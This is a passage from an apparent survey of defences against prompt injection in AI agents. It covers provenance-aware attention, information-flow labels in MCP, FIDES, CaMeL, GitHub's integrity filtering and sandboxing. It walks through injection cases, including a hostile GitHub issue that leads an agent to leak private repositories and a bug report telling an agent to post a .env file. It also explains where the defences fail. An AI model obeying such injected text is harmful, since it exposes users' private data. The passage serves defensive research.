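Role markers are still part of the same sequence as the text they describe. Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices. Hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls, and later networks moved the signals to a separate channel. In 2024 Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to give a language model such a channel. Two later designs attempt this by having the application assign every token a number for its origin, and no wording in the text can change that number.

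Both change attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from that token and the tokens before it, and a score determines how much each one contributes. Normally the score depends on the vectors and their positions, with no separate term for who wrote the tokens.

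*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) describes Contextual Integrity Verification, which gives each token one of five trust levels, from highest to lowest: system, user, tool, document and web. A mask sets some attention scores to minus infinity, which reduces their contribution to zero. The method needs no retraining. Gupta tested Llama-3-8B on two sets with 346 attack prompts in total. Without a defence, 54% of the attacks in one set and 48% in the other succeeded, and with the mask none did. The time per response roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. All the prompts were fixed, although Gupta's threat model assumes an adversary who adapts.

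Gupta also offers a proof that less trusted tokens cannot influence more trusted ones, but the proof requires a mask that stops more trusted tokens from reading less trusted ones, and the mask printed in the paper does the opposite. Reversing the mask would not be enough to protect the answer, because the tokens the model writes take the lowest trust level they have encountered. After the model reads a web page, its answer would be at web level, and the reversed mask would let it read everything, including any injection in the page. The test results may still be real, but the mathematical guarantee does not hold for the design as described.

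Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, propose Provenance-Aware Transformers, which do require training. The application assigns each token to one of four "rings": 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content. The ring then enters the computation in two places. If token i has ring rᵢ, its initial vector is

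xᵢ = (vector for the token) + α · (vector for ring rᵢ)

where α is a learned number that keeps the ring's share from fading. The attention score between tokens i and j becomes

aᵢⱼ = (usual score) + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where B is a table of 16 learned numbers. Training on resistance to injections starts with a large negative value in B wherever ring 1 or 2 reads ring 3, and with zero elsewhere. The model's answer and the user's text thus take in very little from untrusted tokens. An earlier round of training on ordinary tasks accustoms the model to the new components.

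Zhang and colleagues compared this with the same training data applied to an unmodified model. For Llama-3-8B, the percentages of successful attacks were:

| Test set | No defence | Training only | Training and origin components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP (same kind as the training data) | 32.50 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| PI-Attack | 21.30 | 2.32 | 0.03 |
| DataSentinel | 24.14 | 8.62 | 0.00 |
| Math-Tutor | 17.22 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

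Training alone accounts for most of the improvement, and the origin components help mainly against unfamiliar attacks. The components made a larger difference for Mistral-7B, where 17.77% of the PI-Attack cases succeeded after training alone and 0.03% succeeded with the components added.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two attacks that adapt to the defence with full access to the model's weights. The first, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model obey. It succeeded in 50.7% of cases against the undefended Llama model, 3.2% after training alone and 1.4% with the origin components added. The second, NeuExe, succeeded in 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6% of cases respectively, according to their results table, although their text gives slightly different figures. These attacks are a harder test than fixed prompts, and the label remained effective because the attackers could change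 the text but not its ring.

In another experiment, they took the finished model and set table B to zero, leaving the ring vectors in place. Attacks on DataSentinel then succeeded 89.7% of the time against Llama-3-8B, far more often than against the original model. The trained model had been safe because it hardly read untrusted text, not because it had learned to read that text and decline its commands.

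Suppressing ring 3 content would severely limit ordinary use. In the injection examples of the training data, only the injected span is in ring 3, and the document around it is in ring 2. An application that could separate the two would already know where the attack was and could delete it. In practice, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, an application would put all untrusted outside content in ring 3. In the GitHub example, that policy would suppress the whole issue, including the bug report that the user asked about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model also suppresses legitimate content in ring 3, and they propose finer rings for tasks that need that content. Their test of general usefulness consists of open-ended instructions, so it does not measure this loss. On that test, the protected Llama model won 48.8% of comparisons with the original, close to parity, and the protected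 Mistral model won 42.7%.

Architectural signals also require the most from a shared protocol. The labels would have to apply to spans of text and stay attached until the text is tokenized. MCP's annotations are too coarse for that because they cover whole blocks. MCP also ends at the host, so the interface between the host and the model's vendor would need its own field for labels, and each vendor would have to build a model that uses it. The protocol would not have to fix the number of rings if it described origins in enough detail for the host to sort them into rings itself.

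A wrong label would do more damage here than in a prompt, because the model would apply it regardless of the text's content. An injection placed in ring 2 by mistake would bypass the attention barrier. Gupta signs each token's label cryptographically, which reveals later tampering but cannot correct a label the application assigned wrongly.

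## The view that software outside the model should enforce labels

Training a model or changing its architecture makes injections fail more often, but a persistent attacker still sometimes succeeds. Researchers at Microsoft and GitHub therefore assume that an attacker can steer the model, and they let other software decide what the agent may do. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that an injection or the model's own mistake can make an agent do anything it could do at a user's request. The threat model in GitHub's *Security Architecture* also includes agents that an attacker has compromised.

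Microsoft's researchers would leave most decisions to a policy engine, ordinary software that reads labels and allows an action, blocks it or asks a person. They argue that the usual safeguard, having a person approve important actions, scales poorly and makes people less attentive. The engine applies fixed rules to labels that the attacker cannot alter, so rewording an injection does not change the decision. *APPA* (2026), a related design, treats the model as wholly untrusted, and its checks have to hold whatever tool calls the model proposes.

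The technique behind this is information-flow control (IFC), in which the software also passes labels on to anything derived from the labelled data.

### How labels combine

Information-flow control (IFC) is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026) traces confidentiality labels to the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps sensitive data from reaching unauthorised destinations, and integrity labels to the Biba model, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted both kinds of label to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

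Their labels are ordered by restrictiveness, and a ⊑ b means that b is at least as restrictive as a. The join of two labels, written a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

- For integrity there are two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The join of T and T is T, and any join that includes U is U.
- For confidentiality, a label is the set of people who may read the data. Fewer readers means a stricter label, so R ⊑ S when R contains all of S, and R ⊔ S = R ∩ S.
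- A full label is a pair, and the two halves combine separately: (i, R) ⊔ (j, S) = (i ⊔ j, R ∩ S).

A text based on two documents can reveal either of them, so only people allowed to read both should read it. Reader sets therefore combine by intersection. A simpler version replaces the sets with two values, public and private. Reader sets are more precise than both this version and SEP-1913's degrees of sensitivity.

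The agent's software keeps one label for the whole context and joins each new message's label to it. By default, the system message and the user's request are trusted and public. Nobody can determine precisely which passages influenced a model's output, so Costa and colleagues give the output the combined label of everything the model read. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool used.

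Two rules then cover most cases. The integrity rule allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality rule allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is in the data's reader set.

If a system enforces only the confidentiality rule, an injection can still steer the agent, but the damage is limited to data flows that the labels already permit. Enforcing only the integrity rule lets private data reach new readers only when no untrusted text could have prompted the disclosure, which security researchers call robust declassification.

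### Two emails and one reply

The confidentiality rule also catches leaks that nobody intended. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about the figures, which he is not yet allowed to see. The agent could leak them by using Priya's email to answer Marco.

Priya's email has the reader set {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

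{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in that set, so the agent may not send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without asking.

Users would notice that the rule also blocks harmless replies. The agent could not even thank Priya unprompted, because she is not among the readers of Marco's email. Costa and colleagues also have to estimate the reader sets from an email's sender and recipients, and they acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely.

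### Labels and policies in MCP messages

Microsoft's prototype sends these labels in MCP's free-form `_meta` field, under the name `com.github.ifc/labels`. It attaches them to tool results, to describe the incoming data to the client, and to tool requests, so that a server can compute the label of its answer from the labels of the arguments.

The value is a JSON object whose keys are JSONPath expressions, a standard notation for pointing to a part of a JSON document. In Microsoft's example, a request to post a message in a Teams channel has two labels:

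- `$`, which stands for the whole request, is untrusted and public.
- `$.arguments.content`, the text of the message, is trusted and readable by two people, whom the label lists by their user IDs.

Untrusted text was therefore in the context when the model chose to post, although the message itself came from a trusted source. Unlabelled parts inherit the label of the part that contains them, and an unlabelled container takes its label from its contents, so a server can label a whole result once or each field separately, which MCP's own annotations on content blocks do not allow.

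The server can also publish a policy for each tool, in the `_meta` field of the tool's entry in the server's tool list. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, a language for access rules, for these policies. Before calling the tool, the client evaluates the policy on the labelled request, and the result is "allow", "deny" or "ask". Microsoft added two functions to Rego, one that finds the label that applies to any part of the request and one that calls the server's read-only, closed-world tools to look up facts such as a channel's membership.

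### Three messages to a Teams channel

The policy for posting to Teams shows how the two kinds of label work together. It reads the integrity of the whole request, the readers of the message and the current members of the channel, and then computes

missing = channel members − permitted readers

Suppose that Ana and Ben (invented names) may read the message.

| Context | Channel members | Missing | Decision |
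|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Ana, Ben and Carl | Carl | allow |
| Untrusted | Ana and Ben | nobody | allow |
| Untrusted | Ana, Ben and Carl | Carl | ask |

In a trusted context, the policy allows the message regardless of who is in the channel. The user presumably wanted to share it with Carl, and no stranger's text could have prompted the request. In an untrusted context, the policy compares the channel's members with the people allowed to read the message. If everyone in the channel may already read it, an injection that makes the agent post it gives no one new access. If Carl may not read it, the client asks the user and names him as the person who would gain access.

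The policy is looser than the rule of thumb behind it. If a model picks the wrong channel by mistake and its context contains no untrusted text, it will still disclose the message to Carl. The policy also cannot refuse a call outright once the engine has the number of missing readers. The last line of the code denies the call, but the line before it returns "ask" whenever that number is zero or more, which is always true of a count.

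### The GitHub attack with labels

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server, which includes them if the configuration contains the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`. With labels on, the attack of May 2025 would run as follows:

1. The user asks about the open issues. The context is trusted and public.
2. The server returns the hostile issue with the label (untrusted, public). The context becomes (untrusted, public).
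3. The model obeys the injection and reads a private repository. The server labels that content private, and the context becomes (untrusted, private).
4. The model requests a pull request in the public repository. The policy forbids an agent with an (untrusted, private) context to post publicly, so the client blocks the request.

This policy keeps the data from leaving even though the model has failed completely by the third step. It never blocks an agent that works only on public repositories or only on private ones. GitHub's Lockdown mode would have withheld the issue altogether, whereas this policy lets the agent read it and restricts only what the agent can do afterward.

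The policy does not stop every injection. If the hostile issue had told the agent to post abuse in the public repository, the policy would have allowed the post because the context would have held nothing private. Stopping the post requires the integrity rule, which would also stop the agent from answering any stranger's issue by itself.

A separate service, not the server, does this blocking. GitHub's documentation of the labelling code, on pkg.go.dev, says that the package only defines labels. It also explains how GitHub's programmers assign those labels. Branch names are trusted because creating a branch requires push access. Logs of automated runs are untrusted because they repeat text from pull requests and downloaded packages. Draft releases are labelled private even in a public repository.

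GitHub gives the results of a search across several repositories a single label, which is private if any matching repository is private. It reasons that the results enter the context together and the agent could copy them anywhere together. If one result had its own "public" label, someone might release text that had mixed with private data.

### FIDES: keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context

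Under these rules, one email or bug report from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted, and the integrity rule blocks every consequential action after that. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the reason for combining IFC with the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, and a second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads that text.

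FIDES, the agent design of Costa and colleagues, builds on this pattern. Its name stands for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest three emails, to go to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planning model calls the tool that reads emails. The emails are untrusted and the context is trusted, so the software stores the text under a variable name and shows the model only the name.
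2. The planning model has the quarantined model summarise that variable. The software stores the summary in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planning model calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and the second variable. The software inserts the summary just before the call.

The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context, and only the body of the message is untrusted. A policy can require a trusted source for the decision and the recipient while allowing an untrusted body. An injection then cannot add a recipient, but it can still make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary. Requiring a trusted body would prevent that, but it would also block every summary of email.

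FIDES hides a piece of data only if its label is stricter than the context's label, so the planning model still receives trusted fields in full. Sometimes a task depends on the hidden text, such as when the user asks for a calendar entry if an email proposes a meeting. The planning model can then query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. The software enforces this restriction as the quarantined model generates its answer, and records the answer's type in the label.

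The types are also ordered, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text, because a single bit can't contain a command. An attacker who controls the email can still choose which answer comes back.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two data stores, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public, written d₁ =ₗ d₂, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls on one path through the task. Explicit secrecy requires that

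g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

The definition requires the same calls to leave the same public traces whatever the private data was. It does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. An agent that searches the web only when a private file mentions a merger reveals whether the file mentions one, even if the query contains no private text. Noninterference, a stricter property, covers this too, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would in effect ban any publicly visible write after a private read.

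Tests of FIDES used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. With policy checks off, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. Hiding text from the model stopped most of the successful attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. The checks also prevented the agents from completing some legitimate tasks.

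The test favoured the labels, however. The researchers marked every field where the benchmark places an injection as untrusted, so no attack could arrive under a trusted label. They also inspected the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and discounted some, including messages that their policies permitted. The result of zero means that no attack broke the policies, but an attacker may still have influenced some of what the agent wrote.

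### CaMeL: a program written in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, gives the full name as Capabilities for Machine Learning. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a quarantined model extracts it.

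The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The "Sources" tag records where the value came from, and the "Readers" tag records who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Separating the models would not be enough without the tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) works through a plan in which a quarantined model reads an email and some private notes and writes a reply, which the plan then sends. An injection in the email cannot add a tool call, but it can get the model to quote the notes in the reply, which the plan sends as intended. With CaMeL's tags, the reply is tagged private because the notes were, so the interpreter does not send it.

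A label can also protect against a false address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, gives an example in which the program takes only the recipient's address from an untrusted email. An injection in that email cannot change the subject or body of the outgoing message, and the extracted address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can reject it.

Software enforcement can still leak private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees refused requests with their arguments learns about the notes, but that showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. Tags that follow data but ignore the program's branches are also insufficient for some plans. For example, a program that sends "yes" or "no" depending on a private value reveals that value, even though neither word is private in itself.

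An agent that runs a fixed program cannot choose its steps based on what it reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the Dual LLM pattern offers no solution when untrusted data specifies the required actions, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document. FIDES plans one step at a time and can show the untrusted text to the planning model, but this makes the context untrusted, and the policy may then block the next step.

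### Agent Framework and Copilot CLI

Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The developer labels the output of tools that read data and restricts the tools that take actions. The tool that writes files cannot run in an untrusted context, and the tool that posts comments accepts only public data.

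In the demonstration, a bug report ends with an injected request to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post its contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but the framework then treats the context as private, so it blocks the comment or asks the user for approval. By default, the injection would not reach the planning model, because the framework replaces untrusted results with variable names and has a quarantined model process the results. Developers can turn off this replacement and rely only on the limits on the agent's actions.

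The framework uses three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity) instead of reader sets. These levels could not reproduce the email example, because Priya's and Marco's emails would both be labeled private, which would not show that Marco lacks access to the sales figures. The framework also has a trial mode, in which labels spread through the session but nothing is blocked, so the labels don't protect the agent. Microsoft recommends this mode for finding out what a configuration would block.

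GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has narrower support. A user turns it on with the setting `FIDES_IFC`. The program then keeps a context label, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to each tool call. So far, it enforces built-in policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server.

### Filtering before the agent reads

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on routine repository tasks, applies labels at an earlier point. A gateway between the agent and GitHub's MCP server gives every issue, comment and pull request an integrity level, and removes whatever falls below the workflow's minimum before the model sees it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out five levels:

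| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | Content by contributors, including first-time contributors |
| none | Content by accounts without any history in the project |
| blocked | Content by users whom the maintainers have blocked |

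The level depends on vetting as well as authorship. An outsider's code rises to "merged" once a maintainer accepts it, and a maintainer can raise an outsider's issue to "approved" by attaching a designated tag. GitHub sets the minimum to "approved" for public repositories unless the developer chooses another level, and applies no filter to private ones. The hostile issue of May 2025 came from an outsider, so the default setting would have kept it from the agent unless a maintainer had tagged it without noticing the injection.

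Two components share the work. A "guard" that understands GitHub turns facts such as "this author is a collaborator" into a set of tags. A small program called the reference monitor then compares sets without knowing what any tag means, so supporting another service requires only a new guard. The underlying rules, which come from decentralised information-flow control, are:

- To read something, the agent must hold all of its secrecy tags, and it must have all the integrity tags that the agent requires.
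- To write somewhere, the destination must hold all the agent's secrecy tags, and it may not require integrity tags that the agent lacks.

GitHub Next enforces only integrity tags so far. The gateway tracks secrecy tags but does not act on them, and GitHub Next says the filter cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another. An injection that passes the filter still faces other defences, including a network firewall, a sandbox and what GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) calls the staging and vetting of all writes.

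In July 2026 Noma Labs, the research arm of the AI security company Noma Security, reported such a leak. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), a single crafted issue in a public repository was enough to extract data from private ones. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, so the case is not a clean test of the filter, but it does show that the surrounding defences also depend on their settings.

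A gateway can also use labels on tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, in which a developer or administrator labels the confidentiality of the data each tool reads and writes as high or low. When the GitHub attack runs through SAMOS, listing public issues marks the session as low, and the gateway then refuses to read a private repository. This keeps the secret out of the context, but it also blocks users who have good reason to consult both repositories. If one tool reads both public and private repositories, either each result needs its own label or the tool must be split in two.

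### What the guarantee assumes

All these designs guarantee that no forbidden flow occurs if the labels are right, every action goes through the check, and the policy is sound. The main attraction of the approach is that this guarantee does not depend on the model's behaviour. Engineers have to make sure that the three conditions hold.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that clients cannot reliably get labels through MCP, whose annotations are few and optional, and proposes making labels compulsory. It says a company can probably trust the labels of its own tools but would need certification or approved vendors to trust those of other companies' tools. Microsoft's open-source gateway can label the results of servers that send no labels, but for each tool someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that assigns the labels, and write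 or choose a policy.

A simpler method is to guess the labels from MCP's existing tool annotations, treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. The guesses are only as accurate as the annotations, and descriptions of the same software can differ. Microsoft's and GitHub's descriptions, for example, already differ on whether issues in private repositories are trusted.

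Software that enforces labels needs a default for tools that have none. Microsoft warned in a May 2026 post that Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but the framework's reference documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. The documented default is safe against injection, but neither is safe against leaks, because if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salaries, the framework treats the salaries as public.

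The check must also cover every way an agent can act. A shell command that uploads a file can do the same damage as a pull request, and so can a link or image in the agent's answer. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels. The guarantee doesn't fully cover the tools themselves. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, Ntousakis assumes that tools behave correctly, and *APPA* does not cover faulty external tools or leaks through timing.

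Finally, the policy engine will enforce whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. Developers will want exceptions because strict rules block useful work, and each exception moves part of the decision outside the policy engine. Costa and colleagues mention one such exception, in which a classifier checks an untrusted document for injections and the document is relabeled as trusted if none are found. They caution that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. If a document containing an injection got past the classifier, it would be labeled as trusted, and the policy engine would let the agent act on the injection.

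## The view that labels are hints and guarantees belong elsewhere

A policy engine needs reliable labels, and some of the people who develop MCP doubt that a field in a tool's description can provide them. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the protocol's official blog, describes what MCP's tool annotations can and cannot do. Hungerford is an MCP maintainer, Morrow works at GitHub and co-wrote SEP-1913, and Chang works at Amazon Web Services. All three favour labels, but mainly to help decide when to ask the user.

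An annotation is a fixed entry in a tool's description and has no effect on how the model reads hostile text, such as commands in a calendar event that the tool later returns. It also doesn't bind the server, which can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Hungerford and colleagues recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

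The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog had published similar advice in November 2025 about server instructions, which are text that a server supplies and a host may add to the model's system prompt. The post reports a small test of 40 code review sessions, half of which included an instruction to follow a three-step procedure. GPT-5-Mini followed the procedure in 8 of 10 sessions with the instruction and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 sessions with the instruction and 10 of 10 without it. A success rate of 80% is helpful in code review but far too low for a rule that protects private data. The post advises developers to implement critical actions, especially in security and privacy, as deterministic rules or hooks (code that runs automatically at a fixed point).

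### The design dispute of 2025

Dumbris (2026) reports in *MCP Tool Annotations* that Basil Hosmer wrote the proposal that added annotations to MCP. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but he wondered what a client would do with a flag it could not trust. Hosmer was even stricter about his own proposal, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

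The compromise was to call every annotation a hint that clients should not trust by default, and to let each client decide how much weight to give it.

The compromise leaves Spahr-Summers's question to client developers, who must first decide which servers to trust. Hungerford and colleagues observe that most clients trust every server the user has installed. Hosmer's rule therefore never applies in those clients.

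### When a false hint does harm

Hungerford and colleagues consider a tool's title useful even from an untrusted server, because the worst outcome is a bad display name. A false `readOnlyHint` is more dangerous, because a client uses it to decide whether to skip a confirmation, and the tool may then delete files before the user can object.

A false title is harmless only if nobody bases a decision on it. If a confirmation dialog showed only the title, an attacker could title a deletion tool "List files", and a careful user might approve it. Hosmer's rule therefore seems too strict for a menu of tools but reasonable for a dialog.

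With the other hints, the harm depends on the direction of the error:

| False claim | What the tool really does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` is true | Deletes files | The client skips the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` is false | Overwrites a document | The client shows no warning |
| `idempotentHint` is true | Makes a payment | The client retries after an error, and the user pays twice |
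| `openWorldHint` is false | Returns text by strangers | The client does not check the output |

When a wrong hint makes a client more careful than it needs to be, the usual result is an unnecessary question to the user. A client can therefore act on any hint that makes it more careful, whoever sent it, and needs to trust the server only when a hint would make it less careful.

WebMCP's newer `consequentialHint` field fits this pattern. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site for the browser, recommends it for tools that book travel or transfer money, so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation first. A browser can safely believe any site that sets the hint. But a missing hint is weak evidence that a tool is harmless, because the developer may have forgotten it or wanted fewer interruptions at checkout.

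### Five questions for a new annotation

In March 2026, five open proposals would have added annotations or closely related features to MCP. Hungerford and colleagues suggested asking the following about each:

1. What would a client do differently? Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, had raised this about an early draft of a proposal on governance, because he could not see how the annotations would change a client's behaviour.
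2. Does the annotation need trust to be useful?
3. Could the free-form `_meta` field carry it instead?
4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools?
5. Is it a hint or a contract? A hint informs a decision and a contract enforces one. If a proposal is valuable only when the annotation is true, it belongs in the authorization layer, the transport (the connection between client and server) or the runtime (the environment in which the tool runs).

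Two of the five proposals were `unsafeOutputHint` and `secretHint`. Taken in the plain sense of their names, the first would mark output that may contain an attack, and the second would mark sensitive data. The Model Context Protocol charter of April 2026 mentions neither in its list of active proposals, which is not exhaustive, but the list does include SEP-1913, which covers both subjects. The five questions bring out differences between the two flags:

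| Question | Flag for untrusted output | Flag for sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| What would a client do differently? | Ask before later actions | Block tools that could send the data out |
| Does it need trust? | Only when the server leaves it off | Only when the server leaves it off |
| Could `_meta` carry it? | Not between unrelated companies | Often, within one company |
| Does it help with combinations? | Yes | Yes |
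| Hint or contract? | Useful as a hint | A contract, if someone relies on it to prevent leaks |

Both flags pass the first test. Hungerford and colleagues themselves describe a client that treats a session as tainted once a tool has returned untrusted data, and a policy that blocks open-world tools in sessions that have accessed private data. It is less clear that SEP-1913's scale of low, medium and high sensitivity passes, because someone has to specify what a client does at "medium" that it does not do at "low".

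On the third question, WebMCP shows why a flag for untrusted output needs a common name. A shop and a browser maker are separate companies, so the browser can interpret the shop's `untrustedContentHint` only because both follow the same draft. Sensitivity, however, often depends on how a company classifies its own documents, and `_meta` can carry that classification within the company.

The flags are more useful together because they cover two parts of the lethal trifecta. A host that also tracks which tools can send data out could detect when a session has all three parts.

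The flags differ most clearly on the fifth question. A flag for untrusted output is still useful when some servers omit it, as long as clients distrust unmarked output by default. But a company that relies on a sensitivity flag to keep salaries private needs a contract by the maintainers' test, because one server that omits the flag is enough to cause a leak.

### What sandboxes and permissions can decide

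The Model Context Protocol post divides MCP's users into two groups. Businesses want more annotations than the protocol has. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as an obstacle and rely on sandboxes, which let a program reach only approved files and network addresses. An annotation that triggers a confirmation dialog is of little use to an agent running overnight, when nobody is there to respond.

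A sandbox also covers tools that MCP does not describe. The calendar attack that the maintainers cite depended on a tool that executes code. Hungerford and colleagues point out that a single injected instruction could cause a leak in any agent with unrestricted access to a command line, whether the command line came through MCP or was already part of the host. A sandbox can restrict the command line in both cases without needing a label.

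Authorization limits what a server or an account may do. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that the host verify a server's signature and clearance before the first call, then restrict the server to a closed list of tools. A company could admit a mail server but leave its tool for deleting every message off the list. Permissions on the user's account can be just as effective. If the agent in the GitHub attack had held credentials for only the public repository, it could not have read the private one.

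These controls work even when the model follows an injected instruction, but they apply to programs, accounts and destinations rather than individual documents. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) studies the risk that remains when outside content causes a harmless tool to misuse its legitimate access to files or the network. The sandbox has to allow that access if the task requires it.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit with tools that contained hidden malicious code. A list of permitted network destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that sent it to an approved one. In one attack, a tool that extracts text from documents kept material from earlier calls and added it to its next request to an approved service. The researchers generated the variants themselves, so the figures do not show how common such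 tools are. But the pattern should hold more widely, because a list of destinations does not check what a request contains.

The same gap exists without an attacker. In Microsoft's email example, Alex's agent has permission to send email and Marco is a legitimate correspondent. A sandbox that lets the agent thank Marco also lets it send him the sales figures. To allow the first reply and block the second, some component needs a record of who may read the figures, which a confidentiality label provides.

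The remedy Aun and colleagues propose also depends on labels. For each call, their system runs separate copies of the tool, and each copy receives only the documents that its destination is allowed to receive. The system sorts the documents using labels and clearances set by whoever deploys it, never by the tool's publisher. A sandbox can therefore handle documents individually, but only if someone has labelled them.

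### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In a December 2025 article, David C gives a deeper reason to keep guarantees outside the model. Current models enforce no boundary between data and instructions, so he calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a high-privilege program that someone with lower privileges tricks into making a request on their behalf. He thinks developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but not a language model.

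He therefore wants designers to assume, as Microsoft's researchers do, that an injection can misuse any of the agent's tools. He advises them to focus more on deterministic safeguards that limit the system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He says that marking outside text, including with Microsoft's spotlighting, makes attacks harder, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

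This argument is strong against relying on labels that only the model reads, but weak against labels in general. One of David C's own examples of a proper fix is the Memory Tagging Extension, a feature of ARM processors that tags memory according to its purpose. The tags protect the system because the processor uses them to enforce the separation. He also cites CaMeL, which likewise enforces tags outside the model, as one of the first major publications on defence by design.

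### A hint can feed a hard check

Supporters of enforcement can accept everything the maintainers say about untrusted servers and still use annotations in strict rules. The word "hint" describes how far a client may believe the source. Once the client has good reason to believe it, nothing prevents a policy engine from applying the value without exception. Microsoft suggests how MCP's existing annotations could work in this way:

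- Allow every call to a tool that is read-only and closed-world.
- Allow a call to a tool that is read-only and open-world only if all its arguments are public.
- Ask the user about every call to a destructive tool.

The second rule would prevent a leak that a client could miss if it used `readOnlyHint` alone. A web search changes nothing, so such a client might run it without asking, even when the search terms include the unpublished sales figures. Microsoft's rule would block the search because its arguments are private. The rule combines an annotation on the tool with a label on the data.

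Hungerford and colleagues agree with much of this. They list policy engines among the uses of annotations and write that annotations from a company's own internal servers can drive policy. They add that the hints need not be perfectly trustworthy if the engine checks them against other signals.

Sandboxes and permissions can provide some of those signals. If a sandbox blocks all of a tool's outside communication, the tool cannot send data out by itself, whatever the value of its `openWorldHint`. If a tool can reach a service only through a read-only account, the claim that the tool is read-only holds for that service. Other claims are harder to confirm from outside the tool. A tool without network access can still return a stranger's text from a local database, so a sandbox cannot establish that the tool's output is safe to trust.

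The remaining disagreement is about where to put a label that carries a guarantee. Under the fifth question, it would stay out of the tool annotations, and Microsoft's prototype, which uses `_meta`, is compatible with that. Microsoft also wants to reach an agreement with the MCP community on protocol support for both labels and policies. The April 2026 charter does not settle how annotations should interact with trust and security, and the group it established can only make recommendations.

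## Whether models act on the labels they are given

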